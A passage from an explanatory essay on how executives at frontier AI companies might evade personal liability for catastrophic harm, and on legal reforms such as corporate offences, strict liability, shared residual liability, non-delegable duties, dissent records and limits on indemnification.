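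The developers have also had little personal liability to avoid. The main AI laws in California, New York and the European Union penalize companies, and Anthropic announced its trust and the first version of its scaling policy in 2023, before any of these laws took effect. General duties under criminal and company law did exist, so Anthropic may still have wanted to avoid personal liability, but the timing makes that less likely.

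Anthropic has also created a position with published duties, which a company bent on hiding responsibility would probably avoid. Its holder, McCandlish, is a co-founder who helps choose directors and must approve the Risk Reports, so he has far more power than an executive appointed to take the blame would have.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) claims that developers use their contracts with business customers to push liability onto smaller firms that can't test or fix the underlying model. The institute campaigns for stricter AI laws, and the leaflet gives no examples. Even if the claim is right, it concerns which company is liable and doesn't address who within a company is responsible.

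Researchers would have better evidence if Congress passed a law that clearly exposed chief executives to prison. They could then check whether American developers moved approvals to committees or lower-ranking staff, and whether foreign developers outside the law's reach did the same. Companies' internal legal advice would be even better evidence, but they seldom publish it.

### Would it be better to hold only the company liable?

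If only the company can be punished, its executives gain much less by hiding who made a decision. In the earlier example, when the company is always fined $10 million after any harm, the expected cost is $200,000 whether one person or five approved the launch.

In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, Petrin (2026) argues that the law will and should move in this direction. As AI systems act more independently, it will be harder to find the human act or state of mind that most corporate liability still depends on. Petrin would therefore ask directly whether the company as a whole met an objective standard of care. Some American courts already combine the acts or knowledge of several employees to establish what a company did or knew.

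Petrin thinks that harm from AI can usually be traced to a company's poor design, testing, warning or supervision, and that real gaps in the existing rules are rare. In the long run, though, he expects AI to make so many decisions that managers' personal fault will matter little. Managers would mainly make sure that the company has proper systems and controls.

Even then, somebody has to set up the controls and notice when they stop working. A chief executive who cancelled the monitoring of internal agents would have made a human decision, even if the agents then made many smaller ones. Petrin's argument is more convincing as a reason not to blame a manager for each thing an agent does than as a reason to stop asking who ran the system.

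Slabe bases his proposed corporate offence on British laws against failing to prevent bribery, tax evasion and fraud. Under the fraud law, prosecutors must show that someone associated with a large organisation committed fraud to benefit it. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Slabe puts the burden on the company because it holds the evidence.

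His proposal could reverse the incentive to write nothing down. A developer that had to prove it took precautions would want dated test results, the names of the people who checked them and a record of how it answered their objections. The same records might later show which executive had ignored a warning, so company liability could make individual fault easier to prove.

Slabe considers a simpler reform by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, who would attribute an AI system's acts to the company that controls it, much like an employee's. Slabe objects that a company with excellent safeguards would then be as guilty as one with none. He accepts that offences like the one he proposes rarely produce convictions, and hopes mainly to change how companies behave. Civil liability does little if the victim depends on the company that caused the harm. Slabe notes that after the attack, Hugging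 Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing it.

Strict liability would go further. Under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, a frontier developer would owe compensation if its model caused a catastrophe, defined as more than 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims wouldn't have to prove that the model was defective or that anyone was careless, so a company would gain nothing in court by keeping its leaders ignorant.

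The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers under existing law if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the standards for all of these are still forming. But another law professor, Anat Lior, points out that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, such as a self-driving car going through a red light, without examining the source code.

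Liability that falls only on the company is a weaker deterrent when the harm could exceed what the company can pay. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) compares a possible AI catastrophe with Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and the Covid pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Even Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion is less than a tenth of the pandemic's cost, and the company would be worth much less after causing a disaster. A company has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond the amount that would bankrupt it, since it can't lose more than it has.

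Friedman would make the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible company couldn't, with riskier developers paying more. This would give them a reason to watch one another and share safety tools. However, a developer might take more risks if its rivals would share the bill. Friedman suggests that the rivals should pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. He worries, though, that bankruptcy could destroy valuable safety work or let less careful firms buy the company's technology. Nobody has tested the idea on AI companies, and even together they might be unable to pay $16 trillion.

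Personal liability wouldn't compensate the victims either, but the threat of prison or a ban can still influence an executive whose company is already risking everything it owns.

The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that, without corporate responsibility, people could arrange a company's affairs so that none of them was fully responsible for what they did through it. Hasnas (2019) replies that this danger doesn't justify punishing companies as criminals, because they already face civil suits, administrative penalties and public blame. His reply depends on the suits and penalties being large enough to matter, which is doubtful for a catastrophe that the company can't pay for.

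Holding only individuals liable would create a different problem, because a company can pressure its employees to break the law. Oxford Law Blogs (2021) explains that prison is far worse than being fired, but being fired is far more likely, so an employee may rationally give in. Senior managers can meanwhile avoid blame by giving only tacit approval. If the company is liable too, its shareholders and directors have more reason to stop the pressure.

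Enforcing corporate liability also helps produce evidence for enforcing personal liability, and vice versa. Braithwaite reports the view of two legal scholars, Jennifer Arlen and John Coffee, that companies give up evidence against individuals only when they can see that the company itself will be held to account. A rule that spared the company might therefore leave prosecutors with less evidence against its executives. Braithwaite also cautions that there is little evidence that harsh punishment of companies deters crime, and much better evidence that detecting more crime and responding in a variety of ways does.

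### Making avoidance harder

**Non-delegable duties** are the most direct way to stop executives from avoiding responsibility by using committees or pushing decisions down. The chief executive could ask five people for advice, or let a product manager prepare the launch, but would still be responsible for it. In the invented example, adding four approvers would no longer cut the chief executive's expected cost from $100,000 to $20,000. If the duty included asking about unexplained results, deliberate ignorance would also breach it.

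If every signatory were fully liable, though, the five would face $500,000 between them, and each might refuse to approve anything with even a slight risk. A member who argued against the launch could also be as liable as the one who pushed for it. It would be better to place the full duty on one or two people with real authority and judge them only on whether they took reasonable steps. The other members could be responsible for their own advice.

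**Records of dissent** would help to show which committee members supported a decision and which opposed it, as a record of each trustee's vote would at Anthropic. Investigators would have a better chance of proving a particular person's fault, and members who had supported the launch could not easily claim afterwards that they had privately opposed it.

If written warnings gave people a legal defence, they might file a vague objection to every launch to protect themselves. The defence should therefore cover only specific concerns raised before the launch. The safety lead's warning that her team hadn't finished testing what the agent did when it got stuck would qualify, but a note saying that "risks remain" would not. The company should also keep a copy of each warning that executives can't alter, perhaps with an outside auditor.

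**Limits on indemnification** would ensure that the person found at fault pays something. British financial regulators already forbid firms to pay or insure against regulatory fines on their staff. This gave the £81,620 fine on TSB's former chief information officer more force than a larger fine the bank could have paid for him.

A total ban on insuring officers or covering their costs would go too far. An officer who is wrongly accused needs a lawyer, and victims may depend on insurance because the officer can't pay them. The law could let companies cover legal costs and compensation, but not fines, and require a guilty officer to pay the first part of any damages herself. A company might raise its executives' salaries to make up for this, but they would get the raise whether or not they were fined, so they would still lose money by being careless.

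Limits on indemnification could also encourage more hiding of responsibility. In the invented example, if the company pays 90% of the sanction, replacing one approver with five reduces each person's expected cost from $10,000 to $2,000, a saving of $8,000. If the company is not allowed to pay any of it, the same change saves $80,000. A legislator who restricts indemnification should therefore also make the main duty non-delegable.

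None of these measures would stop a developer from moving dangerous work to a poorly funded subsidiary. To prevent that, the law has to cover whoever controls the work, as well as the company whose name is on the model. The Future of Life Institute's bill is meant to do this by covering companies that train or control a frontier model and letting victims claim the full amount from any developer in the chain. It would also void contracts that force customers to indemnify a frontier developer.

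A designated scapegoat could have a non-delegable duty, a full set of minutes and no insurance, and so satisfy all of these rules on paper. A regulator would have to look at what the person could actually do, for instance by asking which launch they last tried to delay and whether the chief executive went ahead anyway.
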